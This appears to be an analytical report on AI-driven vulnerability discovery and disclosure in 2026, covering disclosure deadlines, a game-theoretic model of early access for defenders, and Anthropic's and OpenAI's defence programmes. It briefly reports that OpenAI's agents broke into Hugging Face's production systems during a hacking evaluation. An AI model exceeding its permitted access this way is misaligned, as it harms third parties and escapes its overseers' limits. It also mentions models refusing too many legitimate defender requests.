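Rescorla thought the real chance was much lower. He looked at how quickly people found flaws in four operating systems and saw no clear sign that the flaws were running out. In the most optimistic analysis of his wider data, it took about two and a half years to find half the flaws. With so many left, two people searching independently would seldom find the same one.

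Ozment replied with better data on one operating system, OpenBSD, and found that reports of flaws in its old code were declining. Later work with more data confirmed the decline but found it slower than he had thought. Ozment also used Microsoft's patch announcements to show that people often found the same flaw independently within a short time. He considered neither result conclusive, but together they suggest that rediscovery is not rare.

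AI makes rediscovery more likely, especially if many people search with similar models. Suppose ten attackers are searching a program, and each has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw before the vendor patches it. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 10%. If better tools raise each attacker's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 65%. Rescorla's condition is then much easier to meet, so AI strengthens the case for reporting flaws.

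Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, reached a similar conclusion from a game between vendors, users and a hacker. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily find zero-days, because such a hacker will attack whether or not the vendor discloses a particular flaw.

The same change weakens the case for waiting 90 days. In the table's right-hand column, where attackers are ten times as likely to find the flaw on any given day, the 90-day deadline does worse than immediate publication, while the 30-day deadline still does better. The table probably overstates the danger of waiting, because it treats a day of private attacks as equally harmful to a day of public ones.

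The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* summarises security expert Himanshu Anand's case against the 90-day norm, which he thinks relies on four assumptions that no longer hold: the finder is probably the only one who has spotted the flaw, any other finders will take their time, the vendor has a comfortable lead in writing the patch, and attackers need days or weeks to turn the patch into an exploit. The evidence is strongest against the last assumption, as the tests of Mythos Preview showed. But faster exploits are mainly a problem for the extra 30 days, when attackers can already read the patch.

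Vendors can also use AI to write patches faster, so a shorter deadline is more realistic than it used to be. A shorter deadline gets patches released sooner, but it doesn't ensure that users install them.

### The Oracle's Gambit

A disclosure deadline protects people by keeping attackers ignorant of one flaw. If attackers can find the flaw themselves, which model they have matters more than the deadline. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the AI developer, rather than the person who reports the flaw, as deciding how long the defenders' head start lasts.

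Their model runs for up to 48 rounds of seven days each. The developer first commits to a window of *W* rounds. Defenders get the new AI model immediately, and attackers get it when the window ends. If *W* is zero, both sides get it immediately. The developer can also withhold it from both sides throughout, which leaves them with the previous one.

The attacker and the defender then race over the same few flaws. To protect a program, the defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also work backwards from it to an exploit. Each side attempts one step per round and can retry a failed step in the next. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability that depends on the model that side is using, except that shipping a finished patch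 always succeeds.

These are the estimated success rates per round for Mythos Preview and for Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model before it:

| Step | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turn a patch into an exploit | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step with a success rate of 0.31 takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 rounds, on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker therefore needs

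1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 rounds

to produce an exploit, and the defender needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 rounds

to ship a patch. The attacker is ahead by about three weeks. If the attacker still has Opus 4.6, writing an exploit takes 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 rounds, and the patch comes out about a week and a half before it.

These are averages, and luck matters a lot in a race this short. At these rates, the exploit is ready before the patch ships in about 69% of races if both sides have Mythos Preview. If the defender's head start lasts for the whole race, so that the attacker has only Opus 4.6, this falls to about 45%.

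The danger also continues after the patch ships. In the model, the share of machines with the patch grows by 11 percentage points per round, so installation takes nine rounds, in line with the software sector's average of 63 days to fix a flaw. An exploit does one unit of harm per round while no machine has the patch, and less as more machines install it. Three rounds after the patch ships, it does 0.67 units. On average, the last machine is safe about 19 rounds, or more than four months, after the start.

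The developer chooses the window that maximises

*U* = *u* − *c* × ℓ,

where *u* is the defender's welfare, *c* is the cost to the developer of each round of delay, and ℓ is the number of rounds for which it keeps the model from attackers. The defender's welfare is always negative, because it consists of the expected harm from attacks plus a cost of 0.05 for every step the defender takes. The main results also set *c* at 0.05, so 20 weeks of delay cost the developer as much as one week of attacks on a flaw that no machine has patched.

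### Better models for everyone

Landolt and colleagues estimated the same rates for three older models, so readers can see how the race changes as both sides upgrade together.

| Model that both sides use | Average rounds until the attacker has an exploit | Average rounds until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
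| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

The paper attributes the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps, which can only be part of the explanation. The list was just as long with GPT-4o, yet the defender was ahead on average. The older models were so bad at writing exploits that the extra steps didn't matter. As each step gets easier, the number of steps matters more. If every attempt succeeded, the attacker would need two rounds and the defender four.

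When both sides in the contest over two flaws switch from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, they work faster and the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare hardly changes, going from −13.79 to −13.22.

With two flaws, the developer's best choice for Mythos Preview is to give defenders early access for 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, this reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48. Subtracting the developer's loss from the delay, 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, leaves a net gain of about 2.3.

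Landolt and colleagues tested how far the result depends on the estimated rates by varying them at random, within the range of the estimates, and solving the game again 150 times for each step up to a newer model. The test covered only the case of a single flaw. Early access was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the models. The highest share was for the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, where the typical window was 12 rounds, or 84 days. This is close to the traditional 90 days, but that seems to be a coincidence.

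### How much to trust the 168 days

The window doubles when the number of flaws rises from one to two, partly because the defender can work on only one step at a time. The model never has more than three flaws, because the calculation grows too quickly. Anthropic had found thousands of flaws when it launched Project Glasswing, but it had many organisations working on them at once. The number of flaws per team is probably what matters. A large company could clear its share within weeks, while a volunteer with twenty reports might need much longer than 168 days.

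The success rates are also weak evidence because nobody measured them. Landolt and colleagues estimated them by giving benchmark results to five "experts", including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, who were all the same language model, GPT-5.1, with different instructions. Agreement among them is little evidence that they are right, so varying the rates within the range of their answers probably understates the uncertainty.

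The panel gave Mythos Preview a 29% chance per week of turning a patch into an exploit. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, it succeeded with about 40% of the patches. The panel's success rate is close to that, but a week is much too long for a single attempt by a model that can finish in under an hour. However, when a real attacker's first attempt fails, the model may be unable to exploit that flaw at all, in which case trying again won't help.

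If both sides finish each step in hours or days, most of the danger comes while people are installing the patch. The useful length of the early-access window then depends less on how fast defenders find and fix flaws than on how fast everyone else updates. Landolt and colleagues find that attackers stop relying on published patches once installation time falls from 63 days to about 16 (2.2 rounds) or less. Getting people to install updates faster might do as much good as another month of restricted access, without keeping the model from anyone.

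Some of the simplifications favour the defender. In the model, defenders can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which real maintainers can't. Attackers also never get access to the new AI system during the window, although in practice any approved user could leak it. Suppose 50 organisations have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of letting an attacker in. Over 168 days, the chance of at least one leak is about 24%. Other simplifications exaggerate the harm, since the attacker cares only about doing damage and will carry out an attack however expensive it is.

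The result also depends on how much of the defender's losses the developer counts as its own. In the model, it counts all of them. Commey's laboratory, which counts only a tenth of the harm, would value the gain of 3.48 at 0.35. That is less than the 1.2 it would lose from a 24-week delay, so it would rather release immediately. A developer would have to count just over a third of the harm to prefer the full window to immediate release. One that counts less might still choose a shorter window. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the window a developer chooses can be too short for society.

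No one knows how much is lost by delaying wider release, either. The analysis uses 0.05 for this loss because that value lies in a range where the decision isn't trivial. Early access stayed best at all the values examined for Mythos Preview, but the window got shorter as the assumed loss grew. This supports giving defenders the model first much more strongly than it supports any particular number of days.

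### When a rival arrives

Landolt and colleagues model a single developer and leave competition for future work. In reality, defenders' head start ends as soon as attackers can get an equally good model from anyone. If a developer plans to wait 24 weeks and a rival publicly releases an equivalent after 8, the head start lasts 8 weeks.

The table shows the effect on the race for one flaw, calculated from the same success rates. The attacker starts with Opus 4.6 and switches to a model as good as Mythos Preview when one becomes available. The defender has Mythos Preview from the start and needs 10.2 rounds on average.

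| Weeks until the attacker gets an equally good model | Average rounds until the attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 9.6 |
| 12 | 10.4 |
| 24 | 11.5 |
| Never | 11.7 |

If a rival arrives after 8 weeks, the attacker is ahead again, but only slightly. The window needn't last forever. In the table, its first 12 weeks delay the exploit by about 3.4 rounds and the next 12 by only one more, because by then most attackers have either succeeded with the old model or missed their chance to do so before the patch ships. A backlog of many flaws would make the later weeks more valuable.

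Once a rival releases an equivalent model, restricting access no longer keeps the capability from attackers, but it still shuts out defenders who haven't been approved. A developer should therefore announce a maximum length for the early-access period and say that it will reconsider the restriction if an equivalent becomes public. It should be careful about judging a rival's model equivalent, since it has a commercial interest in ending the delay.

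If every leading developer gives defenders access first, the head start lasts until the least patient developer releases its model to everyone. A long head start is therefore a weakest-link good, like a pause in development. But even a few weeks help a maintainer who already knows which flaws to fix, and a developer can give defenders that time without anyone's permission.

### Adaptation buffers

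Defenders can start preparing for what attackers will do with a new model before it arrives. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period after we know a dangerous capability is coming and before it is widely available. Society can use that time to become less vulnerable.

Toner argues that restrictions on dangerous AI work better when they are meant to delay access for a limited time, rather than to keep it from terrorists and criminals indefinitely, as some people want. Any given capability gets cheaper over time. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the traces in the soil of a large plot of land are enough. The authorities would have to watch more and more people, and would still miss some of them.

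Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, for example by keeping their best models private for a while. They can also forecast the capability earlier, by testing whether their models are close to having it. Suppose an open equivalent will appear nine months after the first model with some new hacking ability. If the developer recognises the danger only when the model is finished, everyone has nine months to prepare. A clear warning from tests six months earlier would extend that to fifteen months without helping attackers.

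Much of the preparation doesn't require any AI. Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for disease outbreaks. These measures can help people who would never qualify for vetted access, and they still help if an attacker has an unexpectedly good model.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, operators of critical infrastructure might be very slow to change their habits, or several new dangers might arrive at once. Toner doesn't apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have little experience adapting to anything like that.

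A supporter of stricter controls could answer that time to adapt helps only if defenders have some way to adapt. If no affordable defence exists against a certain engineered disease, a two-year buffer mostly postpones the danger by two years. This objection seems strong for the worst biological risks and much weaker for software, where defenders can remove flaws one at a time. Even in biology, though, the inadequacy of a temporary ban doesn't make a permanent one possible, and two years of work on air filters and vaccine factories would still be useful.

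A single developer can give defenders some of the time they need by delaying release and publishing its forecasts, but it can't make a water company use that time.

### OpenAI's "defender's window"

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* makes a narrower version of this argument, about cybersecurity. It defines the window as the head start that defenders with the best models have over attackers who use open-weight ones. OpenAI says defenders also have an advantage because they can give an AI agent direct access to their own code.

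In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman explains that in 2026 the company began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, to give them a head start on attackers. He says other companies have since released open-weight models with cyber capabilities only a few months behind. He urges organisations to scan their own systems now, starting with those exposed to the internet, and to let AI help with the repairs.

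In August 2026 OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model that permits more security work. Many defenders had complained that the leading models refused too many of their requests. Only days earlier, OpenAI had delayed a stronger model, Astra, because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). OpenAI thus withheld its strongest model from everyone while giving defenders fuller use of a weaker one, an option Landolt and colleagues don't consider.

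Brockman tried the method on his personal website. GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour, though many probably couldn't be exploited on their own. The fixes could be made that fast because Brockman owned the whole site and nobody else had to approve or install anything. A hospital that runs old software from a dozen suppliers can find its weaknesses just as quickly, but it has to wait for the suppliers to fix many of them.

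OpenAI's experience shows how much work remains after a model has found the flaws. In an emergency effort to secure its own systems, the company mobilised more than 250 people. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, but they also had to work out who owned each system, and 37% of the findings were duplicates. Testing was delayed because they had to build safe copies of the systems in which agents could reproduce the flaws. Follow-up checks then found that some patches engineers had accepted into the code were not running on the company's machines. Most defenders will need longer than OpenAI, which is one of the richest AI companies and was fixing its own software.

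The argument warrants some scepticism because OpenAI sells the tools it tells everyone to adopt quickly, so it benefits from a sense of urgency. It also doesn't say how many months the window will last, and its chart of the gap between defenders and attackers has no numbers. But the company's interest doesn't make the warning false, and Toner, who isn't selling a security product, makes much the same case for acting early.

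Defenders also gain less than it seems from being able to see their own code. Much of the world's critical software is open source, so attackers can read it too. Most organisations that use closed software can't see its code any better than an attacker can. The advantage goes mainly to companies that write their own programs, and these tend to have good security teams already.

A head start doesn't protect anyone from the developer's own mistakes, either. Brockman's post responded to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. He concedes that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do. A private model can cause damage before any attacker has access to it, so the developer has to secure its own tests before it offers the model to defenders.

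Defenders with less money are the hardest to help in time. In *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI asks governments to fund security for essential services and to expand trusted access faster, especially among suppliers of critical infrastructure. It asks AI companies to provide money, training and hands-on support as well as models.

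## What the cyber defence programmes of 2026 achieved

By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were giving defenders money and practical help as well as models. Their programmes uncovered thousands of real flaws, and companies that could repair their own products quickly seem to have gained a lot. Open-source projects had gained less by November, because maintainers had not yet fixed most of the flaws reported to them. Nobody knows how many attacks the repairs have prevented.

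### Project Glasswing and OSS Scanner

Project Glasswing began on 7 April with about 50 organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its models, mainly Mythos Preview, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI driven cyberattacks* reports that $2.5 million of the donations went through the Linux Foundation to two security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since the company sets the price of its own models. The donations can pay people to fix the vulnerabilities found using the credits.

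*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Anthropic then added 150 partners to the programme, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). In August, the company made its newer Mythos 5 model available through Claude Security, which scans customers' code. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, this gives defenders the benefit of the model without opening it to people who might misuse it. In the same announcement, Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. In October, Anthropic reorganised its access scheme into three tiers, and Glasswing's members moved to the Specialized Access tier.

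Two days after that change, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects. It resembles Google's OSS-Fuzz, which tests such projects automatically by feeding them unusual inputs. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company started the service because its models had produced more than 29,000 suspected flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. Projects that join receive the model's reports immediately, and their own maintainers check them.

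In an early trial, penetration testers, who break into systems with permission, checked 97 of the scanner's findings rated high or critical. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. Unchecked reports don't start a 90-day disclosure deadline, which is fair because a maintainer with forty of them may need much of that time to find out which are right.

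### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access to the company's equivalent programme, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general-purpose models with safeguards that allow authorised defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security, and permits riskier work such as confirming that an exploit succeeds. The August model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, belonged to Daybreak Red.

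The programme's largest commitment came in September, when OpenAI promised $1 billion for people who defend essential services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* says the sum covers subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, in the United States and abroad, so it is not $1 billion in cash. The subsidised access has the same weakness as Anthropic's credits, because OpenAI sets the prices of its own models. But training and support are what a small water company is most likely to lack.

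In June OpenAI announced that it was shifting its emphasis from finding flaws to automating the whole process of patching them. It reported in *Daybreak* (2026) that it had used its models to find and write patches for critical vulnerabilities in major browsers, network infrastructure and operating systems, including FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. On 5 November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it describes in *GPT‑6 Cyber* as a major advance in finding and fixing exploitable flaws. OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the limits that a researcher sets.

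### The companies that could repair their own products

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in the Firefox browser. Firefox is close to an ideal candidate for early access because Mozilla controls the code and pays engineers to maintain it. Most copies also update themselves, so Mozilla alone can fix a flaw and get the repair onto millions of machines.

Other large vendors also seem to have benefited. In its first update on Glasswing, Anthropic said that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, that Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before, and that Microsoft expected its number of new patches to keep growing. These reports are encouraging, but the companies also use other tools, and Anthropic has an interest in repeating good news about its own tools. The higher patch counts might also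 partly reflect less serious flaws that nobody would have bothered to look for before.

### From a suspected flaw to a patch

Anthropic publishes much more detailed figures on the open-source software that it scans itself. It counts each distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model reports as a candidate. Anthropic (2026) has hired six outside security firms to reproduce candidates, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. It also sends some candidates to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for everything. The table compares November's figures with May's, which come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

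| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

In an average week between those dates, the models produced about 640 new candidates, the firms reviewed about 190, and maintainers patched about 23. If Anthropic had doubled the number of new candidates, maintainers would probably not have patched more flaws. The number of flaws that maintainers knew about but had not fixed rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460, and the share of reports they had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%.

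Some of this backlog is new. The number of reported flaws in Anthropic's public records more than doubled after early September, so many maintainers were still well within the usual 90 days. The May reports are a fairer test, because by November maintainers had had more than five months to act on them. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of the 1,596 flaws reported by then. The true figure could be a little higher if some of those early reports were duplicates or if Anthropic missed some patches.

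Anthropic probably missed some patches. It explained in May, in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the company has to search for those patches itself. Anthropic also conceded that Mythos Preview was "adding to an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed Glasswing since its launch and is much less impressed. Garrity works mainly from Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list in which each finding starts as a cryptographic hash and gains details over time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, notes that only 7,349 of the 37,966 candidates had reached the ledger. Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as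 withdrawn, a result Garrity called "a staggering failure".

VulnCheck sells information about which vulnerabilities matter, so it benefits when people believe that most reported flaws don't and that they need help identifying the ones that do. Anthropic sells a scanner and has the opposite interest. These interests matter less for the counts, which anyone can check against the ledger, than for what each company concludes from them.

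The two companies agree closely on how many flaws have been reported to maintainers. Poireault lists 4,866 reported but unfixed flaws and 217 fixed ones, for a total of 5,083, compared with Anthropic's 5,087. They disagree about repairs, where Anthropic's total of 629 is nearly three times VulnCheck's 217. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed the same mismatch in September, when Anthropic's summary page listed 421 patches and the ledger 202. The choice of source therefore greatly affects how much progress appears to have been made between September and November, when VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes and Anthropic's summary shows 208.

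Anthropic's higher figure is probably closer to the truth. The ledger includes a flaw's details only when its disclosure window closes, so it may lag behind the repairs. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the 217, which means the ledger's list of fixed flaws can't be complete even for open-source software. Garrity has also traced 442 CVEs, or entries in the main public catalogue of known flaws, to Anthropic. Vendors normally publish an entry when a fix is ready, so this suggests well over 217 repairs.

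VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity had warned that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports waited in a queue, and took the jump from 2 duplicates to more than 1,600 as proof. The jump instead shows that the company had been counting many bugs twice, which is a fair criticism of its totals. If duplicates are as common among all the candidates as in the ledger, about 8,500 of the 37,966 are repeats.

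Garrity's warning was still reasonable. In September, 18 of the flaws whose details Anthropic had revealed turned out to have been patched before Anthropic reported them. Somebody else had evidently found those flaws or removed them by accident while changing the code.

### Which number answers which question

A useful fix rate compares the fixes with the flaws that somebody had a chance to fix. Dividing the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates gives 0.6%, which is misleadingly low because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, and most of the candidates are suspicions that no outside expert has checked.

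| Question | Figures | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are the reviewed findings real bugs? | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | 94% |
| How many candidates have outside firms checked? | 6,376 of 37,966 | 17% |
| How often have maintainers responded? | 3,635 of 5,087 reports | 71% |
| How many reported flaws have a patch so far? | 629 of 5,087 (Anthropic) or 217 of 5,083 (VulnCheck) | 12% or 4% |
| What share of the year's catalogued flaws came from Anthropic? | 442 of 93,450 | 0.5% |

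None of the percentages measures how much safer anybody is. In the last one, a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, counts as much as a flaw in a program with fifty users. All but the last also leave out the flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own closed software. Anthropic doesn't list these fixes. There could be many, since the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June, but outsiders can't check how many the partners have repaired.

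The 94% is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed as real. It includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix, so a finding can count towards the 94% without making anyone safer.

Maintainers also tend to rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. Among the findings that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. The outside firms agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 88% of the cases they reviewed. The firms may be too generous because Anthropic pays them, but maintainers can also have reason to rate a flaw lower, such as knowing that nobody uses the program in the way an attack would require.

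### What happened at curl

curl is a tool for transferring data over the internet, and billions of people use it every day, mostly without knowing. Its maintainers enrolled in OSS Scanner in late October. On 5 November they received 45 vulnerability reports in one email, together with 23 reports of ordinary bugs. VulnCheck wrote its post while they were still working through them. At that point they had rejected 19 of the 34 reports they had published, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and left nine undecided.

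The final results were slightly worse. Stenberg (2026), who founded curl, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five of the 45 findings were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining one was completely wrong, and the proposed change would have created the vulnerability that the model had reported.

Anthropic's 94% and curl's 11% measure different things, although Garrity takes curl's verdicts as a reason to doubt Anthropic's figure. The model had found a real problem in 41 of curl's 45 cases, or 91%, which is close to Anthropic's rate. Only 11% were security problems by curl's standards, which the project had recently raised. The scanner had also rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, whereas the outside firms prioritise the findings that look most serious.

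The maintainers had also dealt with all but eleven of the bugs by 18 November, less than two weeks after the email arrived, so a well-run project can handle a large batch of reports quickly. But Stenberg thinks it is reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial, and he suspects that someone else would have found these flaws anyway.

curl is probably one of the hardest projects in which to find anything new. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, describes a year in which the security company Aisle used its own AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person ever had. A neglected library might get far more out of its first scan. But OSS Scanner is meant for established projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, as Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains, and a neglected library rarely has anybody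 to do that. The service therefore goes mostly to projects that need it less. This is hard to avoid, since sending forty unchecked reports to one tired volunteer could easily do more harm than good.

### Why repair depends on so many people

One company can find security flaws in a large part of the world's software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects within a few months without needing to know their maintainers. Aisle's work on curl shows that other companies can do this too, but one good scanner is enough to find a given flaw, so discovery is close to a best-shot good.

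Repair depends on each project's maintainers, because only they can accept a patch, even one that Anthropic has written. The 5,087 reported flaws belong to 680 projects, and even a brilliant maintainer of one project can't clear the queue at another. For each flaw, the maintainers have to decide whether the behaviour is a mistake, whether an attacker could reach it, and whether a change would break something that users rely on.

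Maintainers can't easily refuse the work either. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg responds to people who tell curl's maintainers to ignore anything an AI has produced. He says the reports are now usually accurate, though far too long, and that ignoring a real vulnerability would betray the project's users. Some of the maintainers also sell support for curl and owe their customers secure releases.

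Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that maintainers used to owe a prompt answer to anyone who reported a flaw, because that person had offered them rare knowledge and kept it secret. Now that anyone can get similar findings from a model, the hard part is working out which ones are real, and a stranger's report saves the maintainer little of that work. Valsorda suggests that maintainers run the models themselves. He also thinks attackers probably have the same trouble sorting real flaws from false ones. The attacker's task is still easier, because an attacker can try to exploit each candidate and stop at the first one that works, while a maintainer has to reach a decision on all of them.

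Even an accepted patch may not protect anyone for a while. Maintainers often write a fix for the newest version of their code and forget to copy it into the older versions that people actually run. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses research on these "backport gaps", which used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. Attackers can look for them too, and the published fix shows them where the flaw is. Users also have to install the patched version, and Anthropic warns that its count of patches does not measure how many people have done so.

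### What would speed up repair

Improving the quality of vulnerability reports helps more than increasing their number. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that early AI reports were "appalling", but that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Arapov especially values a working exploit, because an engineer can run it and see at once that the flaw is real. The exploit would also be useful to an attacker if the report leaked.

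Proposed patches have helped less than one might expect. A few of the patches curl received were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the long report and write the fix. A patch that looks right but isn't can be worse than none, as curl's backwards report shows, so a maintainer has to read the code carefully even when a report includes a patch.

Filtering the findings before maintainers see them saves more of their time. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announces a similar service with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers review findings before helping with the patches. Aisle's staff have contributed several dozen changes to curl's code, which is probably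 one reason Stenberg speaks so warmly of the company.

The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects, did some of the filtering before the scan. Its projects wrote threat models, which describe who might attack a program and which behaviour counts as a flaw. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less, and that maintainers could leave out findings that fell outside it. If the scan of curl had used the project's standards in this way, its maintainers might have received far fewer than 45 vulnerability reports.

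A rough calculation suggests that money isn't the main obstacle to fixing these flaws. If each of the 4,460 reported but unpatched flaws takes two working days to assess and fix, the work would take one person about 40 years, or $8 million at $200,000 a year. This is twice what Anthropic donated at the launch, but less than a tenth of what it promised in credits. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) argues that AI developers must do more because their models find flaws faster than anyone can sort them, and on these numbers they could afford to. But newly hired engineers wouldn't know the 680 codebases or have the authority to change them. Paying existing maintainers who want to spend more time on their projects would probably work better.

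Maintainers could also make some flaws harmless without finding them. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, reports that Anthropic had Claude examine 25 open-source projects for ways to shrink their attack surface, the part of a program that an attacker can reach. Turning off an old, rarely used feature stops attackers from exploiting any flaw in it, including undiscovered ones. The researcher Halvar Flake called this "the one thing that reliably works". The drawback is that somebody usually still uses the feature.

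### Attacks and recorded flaws in 2026

It is not clear that the programmes reduced the number of successful attacks. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, according to CyberScoop. The attackers mostly combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The centre said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

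A rise in attacks doesn't show that the programmes failed. Suppose attacks rose from 100 a month to 130. They might have risen to 150 if nobody had repaired the flaws that Glasswing and Daybreak found, or only to 120 if attackers had not learned from the new patches. The count of 130 is consistent with both possibilities, so we can't tell from it whether the programmes helped. Many attacks also rely on stolen passwords or on flaws for which patches have been available for years, and finding new flaws would not have stopped those.

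The number of recorded flaws is no better as a measure of safety. By mid-November the count for the year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, the technology site Clubic reported. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. A flaw has usually been in the software long before somebody reports it and it enters the catalogue, so the count can rise because defenders are finding old mistakes. It can also rise because programmers are using AI to write more bad code, and the total doesn't show which explanation is right.

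VulnCheck also found that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. Because the number of recorded flaws has doubled, a steady share means that twice as many are exploited. If the total goes from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited goes from 700 to 1,400. The share could also rise later, since attackers may not yet have tried to exploit the flaws added to the catalogue in October.

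Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. At the general rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six. Garrity sees this as a sign that the flaws were never very dangerous, but it might equally be that users patched dangerous flaws in time. With such small numbers, the difference could also be partly luck. One of the two was a critical flaw in the publishing platform Ghost that let strangers read a website's database. If the attackers learned of it from the fix, this is the kind of harm Rescorla worried about, and Anthropic's discovery made websites running Ghost less safe for a time.

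The programmes' harms also include any damage the models do while their developers test them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an evaluation of their hacking skills. GPT-6 Cyber was trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets, which may make such incidents rarer.

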